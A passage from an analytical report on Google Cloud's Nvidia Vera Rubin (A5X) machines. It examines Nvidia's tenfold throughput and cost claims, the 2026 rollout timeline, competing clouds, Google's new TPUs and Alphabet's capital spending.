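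GB300 handled only one request per GPU while Vera Rubin handled 32, so GB300 was probably near the end of its curve, where a small change in the required speed could greatly change the ratio. GB300's result is for 56.2 tokens a second. At exactly 50, it might have served noticeably more users, which would reduce Vera Rubin's gain. The power figures, however, may understate that gain. GB300's 60 kW for 48 GPUs comes to 90 kW for a full rack, well below Wing VC's figure of 140 kW. At 140 kW per GB300 rack, Vera Rubin's gain would be about 17 times.

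None of this measures A5X directly. When Nvidia announced that the first A5X was running, it repeated the tenfold claim without giving a result from the machine. The first user, the London start-up Ineffable Intelligence, trains agents in simulated environments instead of using large language models, so its work wouldn't be a good test of cost per token.

### How 2.3 times the computing power can give ten times the output

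Amazon Web Services (AWS) also rents out Vera Rubin racks. In *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, Buck (2026) reports that the larger AWS systems have 2.3 times the GPU computing power of their GB300 predecessors. He also reports a tenfold gain over GB300 for Amazon's new Ergo model at "high interactivity", meaning a high speed for each user.

Both figures can be true because they measure different things. The 2.3 matches the ratio of the two chips' peak rates in dense four-bit arithmetic, which doesn't depend on the required response speed. The tenfold figure compares total output at a speed the older machine can barely reach. In the example above, a GPU that was only 2.4 times as fast produced 17 times as much output at 190 tokens a second.

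No user waits for each token during training, so training gains should stay closer to the gain in arithmetic speed. In the November round of MLPerf Training, Nvidia (2026) reported up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives the same twofold figure alongside the tenfold gain for agents.

Nvidia's product page claims a larger gain for training, projecting that Vera Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 to train a model with ten trillion parameters. If GB300 trains 1.5 times as fast as GB200, in line with its arithmetic speed, the MLPerf result implies that Vera Rubin trains up to three times as fast as GB200. The gain might be larger for other models, but a company shouldn't use the tenfold figure to plan a training cluster.

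### From energy to cost

In a post before Vera Rubin's release, Nvidia wrote that ten times the throughput per megawatt translates into a tenth of the cost per token. That is true only if each kilowatt of the new rack costs as much per hour to own and run as each kilowatt of the old one. The basic formula is:

**cost per token = (hourly capital cost + hourly energy cost) ÷ tokens per hour**

A source told Tom's Hardware that a GB200 rack costs $2.8 million to $3.4 million and that quotes for a Vera Rubin rack were $5 million to $7 million. Tom's Hardware separately reported Morgan Stanley's estimate of about $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack. The example below uses that estimate and the midpoint of the GB200 range. It assumes that both racks run constantly for four years, that electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, that a GB200 rack uses 130 kW, and that Vera Rubin produces exactly ten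 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200.

| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Rack price | $3.1 million | $7.8 million |
| Capital cost per hour | $88 | $223 |
| Power | 130 kW | 230 kW |
| Energy cost per hour | $10 | $18 |
| Total cost per hour | $99 | $241 |
| Tokens per hour (GB200 = 1) | 1 | 17.7 |
| Cost per token (GB200 = 1) | 1 | 0.14 |

The Vera Rubin rack produces 17.7 times as many tokens because it gets ten times as many from each kilowatt and uses 1.77 times as much power. But it costs 2.4 times as much per hour, so the cost per token falls by a factor of 7.3. Electricity is only about 8% of its hourly cost, so most of the saving comes from spreading the price of the rack over more tokens, and only a little comes from using less electricity per token.

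The cost gain would be 10.9 times at a rack price of $5 million, slightly more than the energy gain, and 8.0 times at $7 million. The two gains are equal at about $5.5 million, so Nvidia's tenfold cost claim is plausible at the low end of the reported quotes but too high at Morgan Stanley's price.

The same arithmetic helps explain why Nvidia's August figures showed a larger gain over GB300 in cost than in energy. Morgan Stanley puts a GB300 rack at about $4 million, Wing VC at about $5 million from purchase orders, and the Tom's Hardware source at $6 million to $6.5 million. With a 30-fold energy gain and a $7.8 million Vera Rubin rack, these prices give cost gains of about 26, 31 and 39 times. Nvidia's figure of 35 is within that range, but it depends heavily on what a buyer would have paid for GB300.

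The example leaves out buildings, network equipment, staff and interest. Ibarra and colleagues made a fuller estimate of the cost of owning and running each machine: $1.84 per GPU-hour for GB200, $2.36 for GB300 and $3.57 for Vera Rubin. At 150 tokens a second, where the energy gain over the 2025 GB200 results was about ten times, they estimated a cost gain of nearly eight times.

They found that Vera Rubin was about 1.5 times cheaper per token than GB200 with July 2026 software at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and three times cheaper from 200 to 250. At 300 tokens a second, it was about five times cheaper than GB300. These figures are for DeepSeek-R1 with short requests, so the saving should be larger for big models and long contexts, as in the MLPerf test.

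### How much of the saving reaches customers

A customer who rents A5X pays Google's rental price, not Google's costs. The customer's cost per token therefore falls by a factor equal to the gain in tokens per GPU-hour divided by the rise in the rental price. The table uses hypothetical prices and vLLM's gain of 7.8 times per GPU over GB200.

| Price of a Vera Rubin GPU-hour compared with GB200 | Customer's cost per token |
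|---|---|
| The same | 7.8 times lower |
| 2 times as high | 3.9 times lower |
| 4 times as high | About 2 times lower |
| 7.8 times as high | The same |

The second row is close to the result if Google added the same percentage margin to both machines, since Ibarra and colleagues' ownership cost for Vera Rubin is 1.94 times that for GB200. Google could charge more while the new racks are scarce, or less to win customers from CoreWeave and AWS.

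Google's margin matters most for slower services. At 100 tokens a second or less, the owner's costs in the DeepSeek-R1 comparison were only about 1.5 times lower than with an up-to-date GB200 rack. If Google charged twice its costs for the old machine and three times its costs for the new one, the customer would save nothing.

Customers also pay for rented GPUs when they are idle. A company that keeps its old machines busy all day but uses an A5X for only half the day would lose half the expected saving. Because the rental price includes electricity, customers benefit from the better energy efficiency only if Google lowers its prices or uses the spare power to offer more machines. CoreWeave describes a cybersecurity company, a coding company and a search company that expect large gains from Vera Rubin, but it doesn't name them or provide bills or results from their own work.

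## From the first A5X machine to general sale, July to December 2026

The first customer to use A5X was Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up led by David Silver, who helped create DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reported on 16 June that the company had chosen Google Cloud's Vera Rubin machines. On 21 July, three months after the announcement, Nvidia wrote that the first A5X was running.

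### What Ineffable does with the machine

Ineffable's reinforcement learning agents act in many simulated environments at once. After each round, the training software updates an agent's policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and the agent then collects more experience.

This loop moves a lot of data between processors. Silver said in October that the fast link between the Vera CPUs and the Rubin GPUs was one of the machine's attractions, which suggests that Ineffable runs at least part of its simulations on the CPUs. If one CPU ran 10,000 simulations and sent the GPUs a 1 MB image from each at every step, it would send 10 GB per step. Vera Rubin's link carries 900 GB a second in one direction, so the transfer would take about 11 milliseconds and limit the loop to 90 steps a second. A Blackwell rack, with half the bandwidth, would be limited to 45 steps a second.

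In July, Ineffable cofounder Lasse Espeholt said that Nvidia and Google had given the company early access, that it was running "almost immediately", and that it was "already testing infra" for its learning systems. Espeholt gave no speed, cost or training results. Nvidia wrote in the same post that Vera Rubin offers "significantly more intelligence per dollar" than earlier systems, but it didn't say how it measured intelligence.

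It's also unclear how much hardware Ineffable had. Nvidia referred to Google's "first A5X instance", which may be quite small. A5X has twice the network bandwidth of A4X Max both per instance and per GPU, so it probably has four GPUs per instance, as A4X Max does. But Nvidia may have used "instance" loosely for a larger system. Either way, one early customer's tests are weak evidence of how A5X performs in a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

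### The October announcement

On 21 October, Google Cloud and Nvidia announced that A5X would become generally available the following month. Some headlines suggested that it was already available. *谷歌云将Vera Rubin基础设施扩展至96万块Rubin GPU* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, said the Vera Rubin infrastructure was already fully available. The headline of *Google Cloud та NVIDIA оголосили про загальну доступність інфраструктури* (2026), in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, also announces general availability, but the article's text puts the launch in November.

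Press accounts disagree about where A5X would start. According to ServerNews, a Russian trade site, it would become generally available in Europe in November. Компьютерное Обозрение reports a November launch followed by an expansion to Europe. Both articles summarise the same foreign-language announcement, so one of them probably misreports a sentence that mentioned both November and Europe.

Google's past launches don't settle where the first A5X machines will be. A4 and A4X both started in Iowa, but A3 Ultra, the H200 machine that preceded them, started in Belgium, according to Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer release notes*. The location matters most to European companies that must process their data within the region, since they may have to wait longer if the first machines are in America.

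The announcement included a second early user, the advertising group WPP, which demonstrated a system of AI agents for creative work. The system was built with Nemotron models and OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents in isolated sandboxes. The sandboxes were meant to protect the resources of WPP's client brands. Компьютерное Обозрение reports that jobs that used to need a cluster of machines ran on a single A5X instance.

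How impressive that is depends on the older machines, which the article doesn't name. WPP was an early user of G4, and an eight-GPU G4 has 768 GB of GPU memory and no NVLink. If an A5X instance has four GPUs, it has 1,152 GB and a much faster connection between its GPUs, so it could easily replace two G4 machines for a model that didn't fit on one. Replacing a cluster of A4s would be a bigger achievement, because each A4 has about 1,440 GB.

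### From a network limit to a plan

In April, 960,000 GPUs was the most that Google's network could connect. Nvidia still used the figure that way in July, when it wrote that the design enabled clusters of "up to nearly a million GPUs" across several sites. The October announcement made the figure a target. According to both ServerNews and 东方财富网, Google Cloud planned to expand its Vera Rubin infrastructure to that many Rubin GPUs.

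Saying there is a plan to install that many chips is a much stronger claim than saying the network has room for them. But 东方财富网 attributes the plan to Nvidia, which sells the chips, and none of the three reports gives a completion date or mentions a firm order. At the rack prices of $5 million to $7.8 million estimated above, about 13,300 racks would cost $67 billion to $104 billion, excluding buildings and network equipment.

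Amazon's plans show that Google's figure of 960,000 is at least realistic. Buck writes that AWS and Nvidia intend to add two million Nvidia GPUs to Amazon's data centres in 2027 and 2028, or about 19,000 a week. At that pace, Google would reach its figure in about a year. Amazon's total isn't limited to Rubin chips, but it is easier to check than Google's because it has dates.

### Fitting more racks into the same power supply

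Power could limit this expansion as much as chip supply could. Google and Nvidia said in October that they were studying DSX MaxLPS, the Nvidia system that shares a fixed amount of power among racks, for use with Google's Vera Rubin machines.

If MaxLPS makes room for 40% more GPUs, the most Nvidia claims, 960,000 GPUs would need about 2.4 gigawatts instead of 3.3, a saving of nearly the full output of a large nuclear reactor.

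The gain probably depends on the workload. Racks that serve many different customers are busy at different times, so there is usually some power to spare. In a large training job, the racks reach peak power at the same time, so the operator may have to slow some of them down, which could slow the whole job. Customers who rent an entire bare-metal machine would want to know whether Google can reduce its power while they are using it.

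### Whether A5X went on sale in November

It isn't clear whether Google met its November date. In early December, its AI Hypercomputer release notes had no entry for A5X, and the latest entry was from 9 November. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because the notes also had no entry for A4X Max, which customers were already using.

Google's *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November*, published on November 30, opens by saying that news about GPUs and their makers dominated the month, then turns to TPUs. A5X isn't among the first 13 updates listed, although one of them covers Z4M, a storage machine that had gone on general sale in mid-October. Google would have had good reason to put a new Nvidia rack near the top, but it had also given Nvidia very little space in its April summaries.

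Google Cloud's Compute Engine release notes from late June to 22 October list no public preview of A5X, so companies that wanted to try the machine before November probably had to arrange it privately with Google, as Ineffable did.

A delay of a few weeks past November would still meet the original promise of "later this year". November would also be quick by Google's standards, at about four months after Nvidia announced the first working A5X. Google took eleven months to go from first showing its GB200 racks to making A4X generally available.

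Neither ServerNews nor Компьютерное Обозрение gives a price, a list of machine sizes or a way to order A5X. Google Cloud has several ways of selling its other GPU machines, and these are a reasonable guide:

- A customer can reserve machines through its Google account team. Since October 2026 the same request can include storage close to the GPUs.
- A future reservation sets aside capacity from a chosen date up to a year ahead.
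- "Calendar mode", which Google introduced as a preview in 2025, lets a customer book up to 80 GPU virtual machines for as long as 90 days.
- Flex-start provides machines for up to seven days when capacity becomes free.

Google will probably sell A5X through account teams first. The machine suits companies that need whole racks for months, and selling this way lets Google choose which customers get the first machines. Cheaper and more flexible ways of buying work best when a provider has machines to spare.

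### How Google compares with other clouds

Several cloud companies received Vera Rubin racks at about the same time. *Computing architecture redefined* (Albertson, 2026) reported on 30 June that CoreWeave was the first to "bring up and validate" one, which means getting the whole rack working and testing it before customers use it. The table takes the other companies with working racks from Nvidia's July list.

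| Cloud company | Racks running | On sale |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | By 30 June | By 1 October |
| Oracle | By late July | 27 October |
| Google Cloud | By 21 July | Announced for November; launch unconfirmed |
| AWS | Not on Nvidia's July list | 1 December |
| Microsoft Azure | By late July | No date in Nvidia's July posts |
| Nebius | By late July | No date in Nvidia's July posts |

Patrizio's *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026) gives CoreWeave's date, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) gives Oracle's. The dates may not be directly comparable, because each company decides when a product is "available" and how many customers can have it.

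Vahdat and Lohmeyer's promise that Google would be "among the first" to offer Vera Rubin holds up well for early access, since Google had a working machine and a named outside customer by July. It holds up less well for general sale, where CoreWeave and Oracle were both ahead. If A5X launched in November, Google beat AWS by a month at most and was still in the first small group of sellers. If it didn't, AWS overtook Google despite being absent from Nvidia's list of clouds with working racks in July.

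For a company signing a contract for several years, the choice of machines matters more than a delay of a few weeks. AWS sells Rubin as UltraServers built on the 72-GPU rack and as smaller P7-Rubin instances. Buck recommends the smaller instances for models of up to about a trillion parameters and for reinforcement learning. He says they have 2.6 times the computing power of the Blackwell Ultra instances they replace. Google announced only the rack-based A5X in April, so a customer who wanted a smaller Rubin machine had a clearer option at AWS.

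Oracle has the better-documented record with very large clusters. According to 24/7 Wall St., OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra on an Oracle cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. That exceeds Google's limit of 80,000 GPUs for A5X at one site, though it is unclear from the summary whether Oracle's GPUs were all in one place. Oracle now plans to expand its clusters to several gigawatts with Vera Rubin.

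### Supply

Nvidia wrote in a July post that production was "ramping up" at more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries. It called this the "largest, most mature" supply chain ever assembled for systems of this kind. The number of factories doesn't show how many racks they can finish, because a shortage of one part, such as HBM4 memory, can hold up the rest. Nvidia didn't give a monthly output figure in that post.

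Nvidia also gave no number for Google. It was more specific about Europe, where Mistral was adding thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs, and Mistral and Microsoft together would draw on tens of thousands. Even 10,000 GPUs would fill about 140 racks. Nebius, by contrast, had just received its first rack, at its site in Finland. "Running" in Nvidia's July list could therefore mean anything from a single test rack to a large installation, and the October reports on A5X don't give the number of Rubin GPUs Google had by then.

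All of these companies buy the same racks from Nvidia, so Google has to compete for its share. Customers may notice a shortage when they try to book machines. Since 15 October, Google has shown a specific error message to customers who try to reserve more instances than a zone's limit for that machine type. The message applies to all machine types and isn't evidence of an A5X shortage, but it shows that general availability doesn't guarantee customers as many machines as they want.

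Early buyers should also expect some faults. In December 2025, nine months after A4 went on general sale, Google warned that a firmware problem in its B200 GPUs could interrupt customers' work, and recommended resetting the GPUs at least once every 60 days. Customers with long training jobs on A5X would do well to save their progress often and keep some Blackwell machines until the new racks have run for a few months.

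## Customers, spending and Google's own competing chips

Google depends less on Nvidia than most of the companies competing for Vera Rubin racks. According to Ars Technica's *Google unveils two new TPUs designed for the "agentic era"* (2026), most of Google's cloud AI infrastructure consists of its own TPUs, and Gemini runs on them. Google still buys Nvidia's newest racks and rents them to other companies, including some that also rent its TPUs.

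### Why Google sells a rival's chips

Google's official reason for offering NVIDIA GPUs alongside its own TPUs, which Vahdat and Lohmeyer gave in April, is that customers have different workloads and requirements. For example, NVIDIA's April post describes how Snap, which makes Snapchat, uses GPUs on Google Cloud to process data from product experiments, and how Schrödinger uses them to simulate possible drugs. TPUs are specialised for the matrix calculations that AI models need, so they would probably be a poor fit for much of this work.

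Software also keeps many AI developers on Nvidia's chips. Most use PyTorch, a free toolkit for building and running models, which Meta created in 2016 and designed around Nvidia GPUs. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) cites estimates that developers use PyTorch for more than 85% of AI applications. Large users often add their own programs, tuned for one type of chip. For example, the software that raised Cursor's training throughput by 41% works on Nvidia racks, and engineers would have to rewrite it for TPUs.

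Nvidia's chips also make it easier to change cloud companies. A customer can rent nearly the same Vera Rubin rack from CoreWeave, Oracle or AWS, so it can compare prices and move if one runs short. TPUs have mostly been available only in Google's cloud. If Google offered only TPUs, it would lose customers who don't want to depend on one supplier.

Google was also short of computing power. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), a week after the conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai said cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. He said Google first works out how much computing power Google DeepMind needs to train new models, then plans for products such as Search and for cloud customers. Nvidia racks let Google rent out computing power without taking TPUs from its own researchers. But they need the same buildings and electricity as TPUs, so they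 don't help where either is in short supply.

### Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI

Thinking Machines Lab is a start-up led by Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI. On 22 April, Google Cloud (2026) announced an agreement to supply the start-up with more computing, including A4X Max machines. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch source's estimate that the deal is worth "single-digit billions" of dollars.

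Google didn't publish the price or the number of GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated that a GB300 GPU costs its owner $2.36 an hour, and at that rate a billion dollars would pay for about 48,000 GPUs for a year. The real number is probably lower, because Google has to make a profit and the agreement also covers other cloud services.

The company's main product is Tinker, a service that lets developers customise open models by attaching small add-ons. In LoRA, a common version of this method, training changes only the add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the model has about 16.8 million numbers. The add-on can consist of two matrices, each 4,096 by 32, with about 262,000 numbers in total, or 1.6% as many. Because the original weights stay fixed, many customers can share one copy of the large model.

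Google Cloud reports that in early tests, Thinking Machines trained and served models twice as fast on A4X Max as on "prior generation GPUs", which it doesn't name. Google expects A4X Max to be only 20 to 40% faster than A4X at large-scale inference in four-bit arithmetic, so the comparison may be with chips older than Blackwell. The faster network could also explain the speedup, since reinforcement learning has to send new weights to many machines.

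In April, OpenAI was using both A4X and A4X Max for some of its most demanding inference, including part of the inference for ChatGPT. Neither company has said how many GPUs this involves. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra on Oracle's Blackwell cluster, so it already spreads its work across clouds with similar Nvidia hardware.

Both companies were therefore using Blackwell chips on Google's Nvidia machines in April. Their use shows that leading AI companies were willing to rent these machines from Google, but not that they wanted A5X. The named A5X users so far are Ineffable Intelligence and WPP.

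Thinking Machines has made a large commitment to Vera Rubin through a deal with Nvidia that is separate from its Google deal. *AI startup Thinking Machines clinches capital and a major chip supply deal*, a March 2026 Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, says the company will obtain at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation systems and start deploying Vera Rubin in early 2027. Nvidia will also invest in the company. By Nvidia's figures for data centres, a gigawatt is enough for about 290,000 to 400,000 Rubin GPUs, several times the 80,000 that Google can connect at one site. Industry executives put the cost of a gigawatt at around $50 billion, far more than the reported value of the Google deal.

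Thinking Machines signed for A4X Max, which uses Nvidia chips, but Pichai also named it as a customer for Google's own TPUs on the April earnings call.

### Four new TPUs in one year

Google announced two TPUs alongside A5X in April: TPU 8t, for training, and TPU 8i, for inference and reinforcement learning. TPU 8i has three times as much fast on-chip memory as the previous generation, so it can keep more of the data it needs close to the circuits that do the calculations.

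In November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more chips. The table combines specifications from Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* with Nvidia's final figures for Rubin. Tom's Hardware calculated the TPU 8i Max figures by doubling those for TPU 8i.

| Chip | Main use | Four-bit arithmetic | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
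|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Training large models | 12.6 petaflops | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s |
| TPU 8i | Inference and reinforcement learning | 10.1 petaflops | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s |
| TPU 8tx | Confidential inference and small-scale training | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| TPU 8i Max | Agents with long contexts | About 20.2 petaflops | Not published | About 17.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | Training and inference | 35 petaflops | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |

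TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package. Tom's Hardware compares it with a Rubin GPU at 50 petaflops and 22 TB/s, which overstates Rubin's lead because the 50 petaflops depend on sparse arithmetic and Nvidia has since lowered the memory bandwidth. Based on the figures in the table, TPU 8i Max has about 58% of Rubin's arithmetic speed and 90% of its memory bandwidth.

The second ratio matters more when a chip generates text for a few users. A model that reads 16 GB of weights per token, as in the earlier Rubin example, could produce at most about 540 tokens a second on a TPU 8i, 1,075 on a TPU 8i Max and 1,200 on a Rubin GPU. Rubin's faster arithmetic would help more in training and with large batches.

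Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, explains that TPU 8i Max is for models with very large context windows, which can process a long document or a large collection of code at once. These models need more and faster memory for their key-value cache.

TPU 8tx competes more directly with the confidential machines in the April announcement. It has the same silicon as TPU 8t, but Google pairs it with AMD processors instead of its own Axion processors. Dotson describes a protected hardware area that isolates the customer's data and the model's weights. Google is aiming TPU 8tx at governments and regulated companies, the same customers Nvidia had in mind for Confidential G4.

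TPU 8tx uses AMD processors from the generation attacked in the TEE.fail paper, so customers worried about physical access should ask whether it has extra protection.

heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that Broadcom helped design Google's TPU 8t and that MediaTek reportedly leads on TPU 8i. Having several design partners strengthens Google's position in negotiations with each of them, just as having its own TPUs probably helps it negotiate with Nvidia.

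### TorchTPU and the cost of switching

TorchTPU, which Google released as open-source software in October, is meant to remove one of the main reasons for staying with Nvidia. A PyTorch program describes a series of operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and a layer of software called a backend turns them into instructions for a particular chip. TorchTPU is a backend for TPUs, so developers can keep most of their code and change a few settings.

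It supports "eager mode", in which each operation runs as soon as the program reaches it. Developers like this because they can inspect the result of every step. For more speed, Google's compiler can combine several operations into one, which saves the time spent writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back.

In April, only selected customers could try TorchTPU. For the October release, Google worked with Meta and with the start-ups behind vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. The release should help companies that use standard software. It helps much less if a company has programs written specifically for Nvidia GPUs, because the company would still have to replace them. Code that runs on a TPU without changes may also run slowly until engineers tune it.

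AWS announced similar software for its own Trainium chips in the same week. According to Wheatley, AWS also contributed code to PyTorch that decouples several important features from Nvidia's GPUs. If more chipmakers do this, switching chips will become easier for everyone, including Google's TPU customers.

### Terms of sale

Customers couldn't yet compare A5X and the new TPUs on price. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, its main product page for the chips, still listed all four new systems as "Coming soon" and gave no prices. The newest TPU on general sale was Ironwood, the previous generation, for which Google publishes prices. A5X had no public price either, although Google had announced the month it would become generally available.

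Google compared TPU 8i with its own previous generation, and Nvidia compared Vera Rubin with GB200, so their efficiency claims don't show which is more efficient. To find out, a customer would have to test the same model on both at the same speed per user.

Google has begun to sell complete TPU systems for customers' own data centres, which Pichai said some financial trading firms and AI laboratories wanted. Google only rents out A5X, but customers can buy a Vera Rubin rack from a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro.

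TPU sales grew faster than Alphabet, Google's parent company, had suggested. In April, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi expected only a small share of the revenue from TPU hardware agreements to come in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. But in the third quarter, TPU systems were already "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth", according to Alphabet's results, quoted in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet's inventory also rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Some of the increase may be TPU systems waiting for delivery, but Alphabet didn't explain it.

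Vahdat wrote in November that TPUs had nearly 100 customers, including AI laboratories, retailers and universities. Google's product page says that one of them, the trading firm Citadel Securities, runs research workloads two to four times as fast at 30% lower cost. The page doesn't name the machines Google used for comparison.

### What the expansion costs Alphabet

When the conference opened, Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. A week later, it raised both ends of that range by $5 billion to include investment related to Intersect, an energy and data-centre developer it had just bought. The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026) reports another increase in July.

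Alphabet spent about $132 billion in the first nine months. Rijo writes that it needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan, which implies a full-year total of $195 billion to $205 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports expected spending of $300 billion for 2027.

Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after paying for operations and capital spending, turned negative in the second quarter for the first time in at least a decade.

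| 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Second quarter | About $39 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Third quarter | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Alphabet still reported a profit of more than $26 billion in the third quarter. It pays for servers upfront but deducts their cost from its profit over several years. It deducted $8.4 billion in depreciation that quarter, only a sixth of its capital spending. The rest will reduce profits later, and Alphabet will need enough revenue from the new equipment to cover it.

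Free cash flow was negative partly because of spending on chips and partly because cash from operations fell by 13% from a year earlier. Tax payments, larger inventories and unpaid customer bills contributed to that fall. But capital spending more than doubled over the same period, and without that increase free cash flow would have stayed positive.

In June, Alphabet announced that it had raised $84.8 billion for the expansion by selling equity, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it also issued $28.7 billion of debt and bought back no shares. Its share price fell more than 11% after the results, although investors were also worried about slower growth in Search.

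Demand for cloud services was much less of a concern. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and its profit margin reached 36.2%. At the end of March, it already had $462 billion in signed contracts still to deliver, including some TPU hardware, and expected to recognize just over half of that as revenue within two years.

Alphabet's published figures don't separate spending on A5X from spending on TPUs or other equipment. The closest breakdown is from the first quarter, when about 60% of its infrastructure spending went on servers and 40% on data centres and networks. If those shares held all year, $200 billion of capital spending would include roughly $120 billion for servers.

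At the rack prices given earlier, a full single-site A5X cluster would cost $5.6 billion to $8.7 billion, or about 5 to 7% of that server budget. Google could therefore afford one fairly easily, but all 960,000 GPUs would take 56 to 87% of the budget. Buying them all in one year would leave much less money for TPUs, so Google would probably spread the purchase over several years.

### Whether Google still needs Nvidia

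AWS also has its own chips, but it plans to add the two million Nvidia GPUs that Buck describes for 2027 and 2028. A cloud company can therefore have its own chips and still buy Nvidia's on a large scale.

IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* cites Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that Google's TPU business is more than twice as large as the next-largest chip business among the big cloud companies. Google therefore has less reason than Amazon or Microsoft to buy Nvidia chips for its own work.

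The main argument that Google needs Nvidia is that its customers use Nvidia hardware. OpenAI and Thinking Machines chose Google's Nvidia machines for important work, and Pichai called Nvidia GPUs "a core part" of what Google offers. Even some models connected with Gemini run on Nvidia hardware, both in customers' own data centres and in the system Google is building for Apple. Google might have lost some of this business if it had offered only TPUs.

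The case that Google is reducing this need depends on what it did later in the year. TorchTPU makes it easier for customers to leave Nvidia, TPU 8tx offers an alternative to Nvidia's confidential machines, and Google now sells TPUs to companies that want their own hardware. But the new TPUs weren't yet on general sale to cloud customers in mid-November, so they had hardly begun to affect demand for Nvidia machines.

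Both cases can be right, because Google can buy more Nvidia GPUs each year while they make up a smaller share of its chips. Google hasn't published the figures needed to tell whether this is happening. The evidence suggests that Google needs Nvidia's GPUs to attract certain customers but could run most of its own AI services without them.
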